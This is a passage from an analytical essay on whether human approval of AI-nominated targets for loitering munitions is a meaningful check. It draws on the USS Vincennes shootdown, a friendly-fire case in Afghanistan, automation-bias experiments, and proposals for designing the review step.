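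A system can also label a target accurately and still give a misleading picture of the situation. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a missile that homes on radar emissions. It may find the radar the pilot sent it to find, but that radar may be on the roof of a school. Schneider, who interviewed him, concludes in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that the real risk has less to do with killer drones than with generals who trust their dashboards too much.

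The information that misleads a human approver need not come from AI. US forces apparently struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in early 2026 because of an intelligence error about the location. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, points out that whether a person or a machine first proposed the target, the people who approved the strike failed to notice that the intelligence was out of date.

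This suggests that the usual objection is too broad. Every commander relies on a picture of the situation that others have assembled from maps, radio reports and staff briefings. Bode herself rejects a neat division between human and machine, because people choose a system's design and label the images it learns from. An operator can also find a contradiction in the picture he is given, such as a plough behind the supposed launcher. He is unable to detect a mistake only if the picture contains no such clue and he has no other way to check.

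A related worry is that the operator cannot see what the system is aiming at. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls many AI-enabled weapons black boxes and says that machine-learning systems adapt in real time and respond to countless stimuli. If so, an operator may know what the weapon did last time but not what it is aiming at now.

For the loitering munition this is only partly true. The operator knows that the planners told it to look for air-defence vehicles, but he does not know how the software applies that category. Perhaps most launchers in the training images stood on bare earth, so bare earth now raises the score. Nobody wrote that rule, and the operator cannot see it in a score of 0.87. Many image classifiers stop learning before launch, however, so testers can look for such shortcuts by showing the software launchers on grass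 and lorries on bare earth. Those tests would be less informative if the software went on learning in the field.

The worry is stronger when software ranks targets or divides them among several munitions. If a designer has programmed it to destroy as many vehicles as possible with each munition, it will rank a launcher parked beside two others above a lone launcher that threatens this afternoon's air raid. Even if every nomination is accurate, the operator will not know why he received this one first or which ones the software held back. A line of text stating the ranking rule would fix much of this, so some of what people call opacity is just poor documentation.

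An officer cannot inspect a sergeant's brain either, but he can ask the sergeant what he saw and check an answer such as "it had a dish on the roof." A language model can also give an answer, but nothing guarantees that the answer describes what produced the score. An operator who cannot question the software needs another way to check its output.

### What a second source is worth

A worked example shows how much another source can help. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 vehicles in the search area are military. The software flags 90 per cent of the military vehicles and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the civilian ones. That makes 180 military vehicles and 80 civilian ones, so a flagged vehicle has a 69 per cent chance (180 ÷ 260) of being military. The software classifies nine vehicles in ten correctly, but almost a third of the vehicles it flags are civilian, because civilian vehicles far outnumber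 military ones.

An operator who sees only the same data as the software, and learns no more from them, has no reason to change the 69 per cent probability that a nominated vehicle is military. He can refuse some nominations out of caution, but if he refuses 30 per cent at random, he spares 24 of the 80 civilian vehicles and lets 54 military ones go. Of the vehicles he approves, 69 per cent are still military.

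He might also have an independent source that is right 80 per cent of the time about both kinds of vehicle, such as a soldier with binoculars who has not heard what the software reported.

| Evidence | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Chance that the vehicle is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the vehicle | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Software flags it and the soldier says "military" | 144 | 16 | 90% |
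| Software flags it and the soldier says "civilian" | 36 | 64 | 36% |

Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before anyone looks, the odds that a vehicle is military are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The software is nine times as likely to flag a military vehicle as a civilian one, so a flag raises the odds to 2.25, a probability of 69 per cent. The soldier is four times as likely to call a vehicle military if it is military than if it is civilian. If he agrees with the software, the odds rise to 9, a probability of 90 per cent. If he disagrees, they fall to about 0.56, a probability of 36 per cent.

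If the operator refuses whenever the soldier disagrees with the software, he spares 64 of the 80 civilian vehicles and gives up 36 of the 180 military ones. The soldier is less accurate than the software, but he makes the operator's approval useful because his mistakes differ from the software's.

The calculation depends on that last condition, that for a vehicle of a given kind, the soldier is no more likely to be wrong when the software is wrong. A tarpaulin that makes a trailer look like a launcher may lead both to the same error. The soldier may also have heard the software's label over the radio. Suppose that half the time he simply repeats that label, and otherwise judges for himself with 80 per cent accuracy. His agreement now raises the probability to only 77 per cent. His disagreement still lowers it to 36 per cent, but he disagrees about only 50 of the 260 flagged vehicles instead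 of 100. The operator would miss most of this damage because he would notice only that his sources agreed more often.

The example also assumes that the error rates hold on this road and in this light, that the 20 per cent figure is right, and that the operator can combine the evidence correctly. It treats every military vehicle as a lawful target, although a military ambulance is not one. A person who looks at the same image as the software may also notice different things in it, which would make that person a partly independent source of evidence. Experiments are needed to show how far this happens.

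Philosophers reach the same point by asking when a true belief counts as knowledge. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a soldier in a tank who holds fire because her data feed shows civilians in front of a building. An enemy has faked the feed, but by chance civilians really are there. Her belief is true and she has good reason to trust the feed, yet she would have believed the same thing if no civilians had been there. Devitt uses Robert Nozick's test, which says that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. An operator who approves every flagged vehicle fails that test even for the 69 per cent that are military.

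According to Devitt, if a drone normally relies on its own image recognition, a human operator and separate intelligence, but loses contact with everything except its camera, it may no longer have enough justification to attack and may have to withdraw. The same reasoning applies to the munition's operator. When the soldier's radio goes dead, the operator can still approve an attack, but the approval has lost most of its value as a check.

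### What people can add, and when

Defenders of authorisation reply that people bring context that no sensor captures. Devitt opens with a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, whose sniper team in Afghanistan noticed a little girl herding goats. She was circling the team and radioing its position to the Taliban. The team did not shoot her, although a weapon might have classified her as a lawful target. The label "person reporting our position" would have been accurate but would have left out almost everything the snipers responded to.

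The story is good evidence that people can supply what a label omits, but the snipers were on the hillside and could see the girl. An operator with live video might also have recognised that she was a child. Having a human operator would not have helped her if he saw only a map symbol, because he would have needed someone else to tell him that.

The person also doesn't always have more recent information than the machine. Devitt imagines a child walking into a building after a missile has been launched. If the missile can detect her and turn away, it has information in the last seconds that the person who approved the attack lacked. People understand the context best where they have watched a place for a long time, but software may do better where something changes faster than anyone can react.

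Another reply is that people can supply orientation earlier, during planning, when they have days rather than seconds. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon and to define human judgement across the whole engagement. Bode similarly describes models of control that cover a system's whole life, from research and testing to use and review.

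Suppose the planners in the worked example learn that in harvest week only 5 per cent of the vehicles on this road are military. The same software now flags 45 military and 95 civilian vehicles in every 1,000, and the chance that a flagged vehicle is military drops from 69 to 32 per cent. The operator could not work this out from his screen, because the image and the label are the same as before. A planner who knew about the harvest could keep the munition off that road.

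However, planning cannot provide information about what happens afterwards. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who observes that a combatant may surrender or be wounded, and that civilians may enter the area after the weapon does. The enemy also responds to the plan. Johnson quotes Clausewitz's remark that in war the will acts on "an animate object that reacts". For example, a commander who has lost three launchers on open ground will park the fourth beside a clinic.

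Both replies depend on people using context and a little time well, which they failed to do in some well-documented cases.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that could track many aircraft at once but did not identify their type. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the system's sensor data were accurate and showed an aircraft inside a civil air corridor, climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code.

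The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, misidentified the airliner as an Iranian F-14. An operator had queried the aircraft's transponder and received a single reply on a military mode, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought another aircraft had probably sent it, perhaps one on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the joint civil and military airport the airliner had left. The operator had set his equipment to listen there and had to move the setting by hand as the airliner flew on. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the identification.

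In the last minute or so, a petty officer reported repeatedly that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console showed it climbing. Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject data that do not fit. The officer who advised the captain on air threats said he "had no reason to doubt" the men who made the reports, which he passed on without checking the readout in front of him.

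Captain Will Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four minutes and had less than one minute to decide. His display was set to show the gunboats, and the large screens in the control room could not show altitude as it changed. He still exercised some judgement, holding fire at 20 nautical miles, where he had permission to shoot, because nobody had detected the electronic emissions he would have expected from an attacker. He fired when the aircraft was about nine miles away.

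That permission is the closest thing in the case to authorisation of a nomination. The ship told the joint task force commander that it meant to engage an approaching Iranian F-14, and asked him to agree. He agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. He was a senior officer with a broad view of the Gulf, but he knew only what the ship had told him about the aircraft.

So people did supply orientation on the *Vincennes*, and much of it was true. They knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, that Iranian jets had taken off from there to attack US forces in April, and that intelligence had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. None of this was in the radar data. These facts made an attack seem likely, and then people misread the data that should have corrected that impression. In Endsley's scheme of errors, which *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and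 critical care in 200 cases* reproduces, this is a misperception at Level 1 combined with an incorrect mental model at Level 2.

Three other men supported the petty officer's report of a descent, but the inquiry doubted that they had reached that view independently. Using the figures from the vehicle example, if four independent observers, each right 80 per cent of the time, all say "military", they raise a 69 per cent probability to 99.8 per cent. If three of them are repeating the fourth, it rises only to 90 per cent, but a captain with less than a minute to decide hears the same four reports in either case.

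The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have settled the issue. He added that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted no differently. If Crowe was right, much of the fault lay in the crew's expectations before the airliner took off. Ships in the region had guidance to treat every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist had it corrected. Defenders of planning recommend supplying orientation in advance, but in this case the orientation that planning supplied was wrong.

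The actions of a second US ship suggest that human failure was not inevitable. The frigate *Sides* was about 18 miles away and tracked the same airliner. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that its crew judged the aircraft non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before the *Vincennes* fired. If the task force commander had asked the *Sides* before he agreed to the launch, he might have had a real second opinion. But he agreed about three minutes before the launch, when the crew of the *Sides* may not yet have reached their judgment.

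### A mistaken engagement in Afghanistan

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) recalls a case with fewer machines and more first-hand knowledge. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, twenty hours into a firefight that lasted twenty-seven. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

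Ramos was on the ridge, knew his men and had been fighting there all day, so he had far more of what the table above lists than the munition's operator is likely to have. He writes that every input supported the same conclusion. His sources also look more independent than those on the *Vincennes*, since an intercepted radio message and a sniper's scope fail for different reasons.

But they may not have addressed the same question. The intercepts showed that enemy fighters were near, but not that the figures in the scopes were those fighters. The snipers could see movement, which could also have come from friendly troops. A report that is equally likely whether the people in view are enemies or Rangers does not change the odds that they are enemies. Ramos needed evidence that could distinguish the two, such as the current position of every friendly unit on the ridge. This is a reconstruction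 from a short account, and fatigue, smoke and terrain may have mattered more.

Ramos still concludes that people must keep the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that soldiers read intent and context where computers only compare patterns. He is more willing to trust autonomous weapons at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less clutter. His own story shows that people can be present, experienced and acting in good faith and still fail, though it does not show that a machine would have done better on that ridge. The crew of the *Vincennes* also failed, in one of the settings where he thinks machines may cope.

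Two disasters cannot show how often human judgement prevents one, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew correctly leaves an airliner alone. The *Sides* appears in the record only because the *Vincennes* fired. The cases do show that a person's context will not necessarily correct a mistaken picture.

Ramos thinks the outcome might have changed if an AI system had combined the sensor feeds that day and flagged contradictions between them. The person would form a view and the machine would check it, which reverses the order of authorisation. After the *Vincennes* inquiry, Crowe recommended that the Navy look into a much simpler aid, displaying the word "ascending" or "descending" beside an aircraft on the large screen.

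## What experiments show about people approving machine recommendations

The *Vincennes* inquiry reconstructed one failure in detail. Experimenters choose in advance which of a machine's recommendations will be wrong, so they can count failures. They can also show the same error to people who divide the work with the machine in different ways.

Much of this research builds on *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The model divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and a designer can automate each of these four stages to a different level. The stages correspond to Boyd's observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Wang and Pinto describe orienting as processing sensory information, understanding it and making predictions from it. This roughly matches the model's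 analysis stage, though Boyd's orientation was broader.

The loitering munition's software does the first two stages and, by nominating one vehicle, most of the third. In another design, the software would stop after the second stage. It would mark and label every vehicle it found, and the operator would work out for himself which to attack, if any. Both designs keep the operator "in the loop", but experiments suggest that people cope differently with the machine's mistakes in each.

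### When the aid recommends an action

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared the two kinds of help in a simulated command task. Eighteen people decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target, using an aid that sometimes organised the relevant information and sometimes recommended engagements. The aid was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. When the more reliable aid made a mistake, a wrong recommendation reduced people's accuracy more than wrongly organised information did. When the less reliable aid made a mistake, both kinds of mistake reduced accuracy.

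A likely explanation is that people who receive a recommendation can skip comparing the options, while those who receive organised information still have to compare them and may notice a figure that looks wrong. But eighteen people in a simplified simulation are a small basis for a rule about weapons, and the result for the less reliable aid shows that bad information also misleads people.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) defends a broader version of the finding. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later stages of a task or does more within a stage. The lumberjack effect is that more automation improves performance and lightens the workload while the machine works, but makes performance worse when the machine fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

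The evidence comes from an earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated the ranks with the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better routine performance (0.51), worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34), and poorer situation awareness (−0.29). In a separate analysis of six experiments in which automation crossed from analysing information to selecting an action, the correlation rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

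If that last figure is sound, it counts against relying on authorisation, because a machine that nominates targets has already crossed the line. But the figure seems to rest on only two of the six experiments, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, and members of the same research team ran both. A rank correlation also shows the direction of an effect but not its size. With two conditions, a single statistically significant difference produces a correlation of −1, whether people did slightly worse or much worse.

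People in these breakdowns knew that the aid had failed, as they did in Endsley's navigation experiment. The munition's operator, however, has to notice a wrong label without an alarm. The meta-analysis counted accepting wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, and the correlation for situation awareness was much weaker. The meta-analysis therefore supports the general worry about automated selection better than it supports any estimate of how often an authorising operator would miss a mistake.

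Some evidence favours leaving the last step to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight simulation in which the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under this arrangement than under fuller automation, and the paper recommends that they keep control of release. Authorisation may therefore keep people more attentive than having nothing to do would. But response times do not show whether a pilot would have refused a target that the computer had misidentified.

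### The dispute over realistic work

Students took part in most of the 18 experiments, and few of the tasks resembled a real job. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale power plant simulator. The crews carried out test procedures on a pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. As automation increased, their situation awareness rose, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. They handled failures no worse, and their workload did not fall.

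Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, while the computer support went on working. An aid that helps crews manage faults might well help them with a stuck valve, but we can learn little from this about what they would do if the aid itself suggested a wrong step. Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings mattered at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance. As automation increased, crews also rated themselves as having more of the problems that the lumberjack effect predicts.

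The objection about the valve seems decisive on the question of authorisation. A stuck valve, like a launcher that drives away during the attack, is a problem in the world that a good aid helps the operator notice. When the aid labels a lorry as a launcher, the fault is in the aid itself. Jamieson and Skraaning's crews never met that kind of fault, so their results can't show that trained people would catch it.

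Jamieson and Skraaning are harder to dismiss when they argue, in a response to David Kaber, that human-factors research should move away from artificial situations and towards the problems that designers of real systems face. They agree with Kaber that models based on how one person processes information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. A nuclear crew has written procedures, colleagues who question one another and years of practice with the same plant, all of which a student with a new interface lacks. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether the effect holds in real workplaces.

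### Advice about whom to attack

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, when people miss something because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, when they act on wrong advice. The munition's operator makes an error of omission if he overlooks a launcher that the software did not flag, and an error of commission if he approves an attack on a lorry that it wrongly flagged. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

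The combat system on the *Vincennes* did not identify types of aircraft, so the crew misread its data rather than overruling a recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) mistakenly cites the incident as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that the system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer.

Experiments can separate the two tendencies. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues put volunteers through a simulation of drone warfare and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, volunteers saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol that meant either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and said which symbol it had carried. After hearing a robot's opinion, they answered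 again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed with them at random.

| | In the laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or hold reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

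The laboratory figures imply that when the robot contradicted a correct answer, volunteers kept that answer a little less than half the time. In every 100 rounds where the robot disagreed, they started with about 72 correct answers and 28 wrong ones, changed 58 answers, and ended with 54 correct. They must therefore have abandoned about 38 correct answers and corrected about 20 wrong ones, so they kept about 34 of the original 72 correct answers. That share is the experiment's closest equivalent to a catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that an authorising person rejects.

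Following the robot was reasonable given what the online volunteers believed. They rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and when two judges disagree about a question with only two possible answers, it makes sense to follow the one who is right more often. People who changed their answers had also been less confident in them to begin with. But nobody had given the volunteers good grounds for thinking the robot was better, and because they were never told whether an answer was correct, they learned nothing about its reliability over 12 rounds. The munition's operator is in much the same position if no other drone films what his strikes hit.

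The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot in the room influenced people no more than its image on a screen. Online, volunteers reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when a human-like robot disagreed and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. A label on a screen may therefore be enough to change an operator's decision.

The main weakness of the task is that the returning image contained nothing that could settle the question, so volunteers had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's opinion. An operator with a sharp picture of a vehicle can at least look for a plough behind it. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and recommend further tests with soldiers and others who have relevant expertise. Volunteers did show some caution, as they were less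 willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies.

### What military training changes

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn used a task whose answers people could check. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes the original experiment, which covered 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They had either seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of the advice was wrong.

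Over-reliance on the AI was greatest among people who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

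| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct in untimed practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than people | −6.9% | +26.6% |

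The overall rates of changing are higher in the paper's summary statistics, at 14 and 23 per cent, but the gap between the groups is similar. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and had better calibrated trust. They suggest West Point's training may be the reason, but accept that their experiment cannot prove it.

The practice rounds suggest a simpler explanation. The public's 52 per cent is about what guessing between two answers would produce, so many of them apparently could not do the task or did not try. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. The cadets could recognise the aircraft, and may have kept their answers because they had good reason to trust them. On this reading, the result supports training operators to recognise vehicles, but doesn't show that lessons about AI make people more sceptical of it. The cadets also took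 the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more familiar.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment it gained them nothing, because both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often. An officer who has learned to trust tested systems will trust a system the right amount only if it was tested in conditions like his own. A score of 0.87 from a munition tested in another country's landscape could mislead him.

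The headline figure, that members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of 1,592 easier rounds, seems to understate how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it. The 702 participants each had five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in about four-ninths of them, or about 1,560 rounds. The 1,592 therefore seems to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, even those in which the advice was right. If half of the advice was wrong, people followed it in about 18 per cent of the rounds with wrong advice. The rate would be higher still among those who started with the correct answer, since only they could be misled. A catch rate must be calculated from wrong recommendations alone, because including correct ones makes people look better at catching errors than they are.

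Cadets are more like the people who will authorise attacks than most experimental volunteers are, but they are still students, and these spent about 12 minutes on a survey for a small amount of course credit. A trained crew might do better because its members know the vehicles and question one another, or worse because it will work for months with software that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 50 correct nominations this week has more reason to trust the next one than Holbrook's volunteers had, and less practice in finding faults.

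In both sets of experiments, the researchers arranged the advice themselves and described it as coming from an AI, without using any recognition software. Real software makes mistakes for reasons that may also mislead the operator, like the tarpaulin over the trailer. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now tend to look plausible. A language model could also offer reasons for a wrong answer, which none of these aids did. The experiments' results therefore can't establish how often operators would catch a current system's mistakes.

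People seem warier when a machine gives openly moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from 2025, compared a robot and a human as advisers on ethical military decisions. Participants often questioned whether the robot understood morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some would use it for information but not for advice. None of the participants advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly, although people who defer to a machine may not notice or admit it.

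This wariness might not help the munition's operator much. The software shows him the words "air-defence vehicle" and a number, with a request for approval. The words and number look like a report of fact rather than a claim that killing the crew would be right. If people are sceptical of a machine's moral judgements but accept its detections, they may approve a nomination because it looks like a detection.

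### Whether the machine should inform or propose

Taken together, the experiments moderately support having the machine supply information and the person make the decision, at least where the machine's mistakes are dangerous and the person can see enough to find them. They don't show that this is always better. Recommendations help when they are right, so the choice depends on how often they are wrong.

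Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator who receives recommendations judges 95 cases in 100 correctly when the software is right and 40 in 100 when it is wrong. Given only the information, he judges 90 and 60 correctly in the same two kinds of case. The recommendation therefore adds five correct judgements per 100 when the software is right and removes 20 when it is wrong. The two designs produce the same number of correct judgements if the software errs in one case in five, since 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 × 20. If it errs less often, the recommendation produces more correct judgements overall.

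This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If killing a lorry driver by accepting a wrong recommendation is four times as bad as letting a launcher go by rejecting a correct one, the break-even point drops to an error rate of about 6 per cent. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, 31 per cent of the flagged vehicles were civilian, so the operator should have information and make his own decision whether or not the two mistakes are weighted equally.

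If Lyell and Coiera are right, an operator will catch a smaller share of the software's errors as the software improves and errors become rarer. He might catch 20 wrong nominations in 100 instead of 40. Better software could still lead to fewer wrongful attacks overall, because there would be fewer wrong nominations to approve, but a planner who expected the operator to keep catching 40 per cent of them would overestimate his contribution.

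An operator also needs time and information to form his own decision. If he has a still image and four seconds, replacing "attack this vehicle?" with "this is an air-defence vehicle" changes very little except the wording. Armies may be reluctant to give him more, since they buy such software largely for speed. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Pentagon's Maven system matched, with about 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the invasion of Iraq, but 20 people cannot examine every target as closely as 2,000 could.

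Whether people make a judgement before or after seeing the machine's answer may matter as much as the form of the advice. Holbrook's volunteers and the West Point cadets all gave their own answer first. An operator who authorises a nomination sees the machine's label first, so he has no earlier answer to defend and may never find out what he would have thought without it. The volunteers had an earlier answer to defend and still gave up about half of their correct answers when the robot disagreed. An operator who starts with the machine's answer would probably not resist it more than they did, unless he knows the vehicles much better than they knew the symbols.

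## How to design, staff and test an authorisation step

Much of the work of designing an authorisation step is making sure that the operator has his own answer to compare with the machine's, and the time and authority to act on it.

An authorisation step follows a set order. The reviewer of a nomination establishes certain facts, consults evidence, takes at least a minimum time, approves or refuses, and gives reasons. Someone later checks whether the decision was right. Poor design can reduce any of these steps to a formality.

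### What the reviewer has to establish

Before approving an attack by the loitering munition, the reviewer should be able to answer four questions:

1. What is the target, whose is it, and has its crew abandoned it or surrendered?
2. Who else is there? An image with no people in it doesn't show that the farmhouse is empty.
3. How much civilian harm should he expect, and what would the attack achieve?
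4. Could the force get the same result with less harm, for instance by waiting until the launcher leaves the farm or by using a smaller warhead?

These questions follow the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) collects similar lists from several organisations. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, for example, asks for enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target, its military significance and the likely incidental harm.

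A post also needs a rule for questions that the reviewer can't answer. The simplest rule bars him from approving the attack and gives him a separate "I don't know" button. Some attacks on real launchers will not happen as a result. Without the rule, a reviewer who has heard nothing about the farmhouse may take the lack of bad news as a reason to approve.

Different people can answer different questions. An analyst might estimate the harm while the reviewer works on identity, which saves time and sends each question to whoever knows most about it. But someone has to combine the answers. If the vehicle is 90 per cent likely to be a launcher and the farmhouse is 90 per cent likely to be empty, and the two are unrelated, the chance that both are true is only 81 per cent.

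DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that a person need not review everything the system reviewed, just as a conductor need not play every instrument. That is fair for raw sensor data, but a conductor can hear a wrong note. The reviewer likewise needs some source of information that would reveal a wrong label.

### Independent evidence, and when to show the label

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper on software agents rather than weapons, argues that people cannot reliably catch a system's errors by reviewing its outputs alone. Planners can require a second source, such as the soldier with binoculars, for every nomination or only for doubtful ones. Checking only the doubtful ones takes much less work, but if the software's own confidence score decides which those are, the wrong nominations with the highest scores get the least scrutiny. A reasonable compromise is to require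 a second source whenever there are buildings nearby, and for a random share of the remaining nominations.

The reviewer can judge before or after seeing the machine's answer. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested both orders on people reading X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others recorded a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI's confidence in a finding passed 0.6, participants' likelihood of reporting it jumped by 24 percentage points in the first group and by 11 in the second. An X-ray that scores 0.59 should look much like one that scores 0.61, so the jump mostly reflects the influence of the machine's answer.

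Other experiments support the same conclusion about reliance, but their evidence on accuracy is less clear. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who see the machine's answer first decide faster and feel more confident, while people who judge first rely less on wrong recommendations. But one of the studies it cites found no significant difference in accuracy. That could happen if people who resist wrong advice also resist good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the machine's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or make people stick to their own mistakes.

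Having the reviewer judge first still seems the better default for attacks, because a wrong approval kills someone, while a launcher spared by a wrong refusal can often be attacked later. The case for it is weaker when the target is about to fire or the reviewer is bad at recognising vehicles.

Removing the label from an image does not fully hide it, because the reviewer knows what the software is looking for and that it sends an image only when it has found something. To hide that, the post would have to mix in vehicles that the software did not flag, and if these made up half of the images, the workload would double. An option that adds less work is to hide only the label and the score and ask him what the vehicle is, with "lorry", "tractor" and "can't tell" among the choices. He will still suspect a launcher, but he has to look for its features before he says so.

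### Time, refusal and reasons

A minimum review time is easy to enforce by locking the "approve" key for, say, 60 seconds, but the reviewer can wait out the delay without examining the case. Keeping the key locked until he has answered the four questions requires some work from him, though he may click through them without thinking. A post can use both methods. To choose the minimum time, planners could give crews cases with known answers under several time limits and see where extra time stops improving their decisions. Without such a trial, a minimum of 60 seconds is as much a guess as ARI's five.

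The lock should apply only to approval, since a reviewer who sees a child beside the vehicle should be able to refuse at once. A nomination that nobody answers has to lapse, because if the weapon could attack without an answer, the reviewer would be supervising it rather than authorising its attacks.

Refusing should take no more key presses than approving, and neither should be the default. It is harder to ensure that refusing does not harm a reviewer's career. One of the five principles of oversight in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is that overriding the machine carries "no career cost under a throughput metric". A headquarters that ranks reviewers by nominations cleared per hour breaks this principle, because a careful refusal may take a telephone call and ten minutes but counts for no more than a quick approval.

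Planners also have to decide whether a refusal is final. A commander may know something the reviewer does not, which is a reason to let commanders overrule refusals. But if they do so routinely, reviewers will learn that refusing is pointless. Requiring commanders to name new evidence in writing would let them overrule a refusal but discourage them from doing so casually.

The reviewer should record his reasons before he learns how the attack went. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has drafted guidance on a similar problem in automated decisions about people, such as job applicants, where someone can click to approve a decision without judging it. The guidance doesn't govern attacks. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it stresses clear records of how and when a person took part. It also requires a person to assess every decision, because occasional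 spot checks leave some unexamined.

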